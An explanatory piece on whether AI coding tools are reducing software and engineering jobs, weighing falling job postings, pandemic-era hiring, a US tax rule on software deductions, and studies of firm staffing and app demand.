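Software job postings began to fall before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be the only cause. Postings on the job site Indeed more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, but by early 2025 they were about 35% below their early 2020 level. The fall began as interest rates rose and technology firms stopped their pandemic hiring. From 2022, American tax law also made companies spread the deduction for software development over several years. Congress reversed this for domestic work in July 2025. If the tax change was the main cause, junior hiring since then should have recovered more in software than in other occupations exposed to AI.

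Firms that adopted coding agents haven't clearly cut staff. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment, and their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. They can't rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers, and firms could also have shifted from juniors to seniors without changing the total. At the company He and colleagues studied, total pull requests tripled while pull requests per developer doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some may have been managers using AI to write code they would previously have left to their teams.

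Cheaper code will support more jobs only if people want more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that developers were releasing more new apps overall on four app marketplaces, but that people weren't using new apps any more than before. This suggests weak demand for consumer apps. The marketplaces don't include software that companies build for their own use, so the study provides little evidence about demand for it.

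Official figures can't yet show much about AI's effect on physical engineering. The Bureau doesn't count licensed engineers separately, and demand for civil engineers depends heavily on how much governments spend on roads, water and power. A firm whose engineers finish their drawings in half the time may still hire more engineers if it has a long backlog of bridges to repair.
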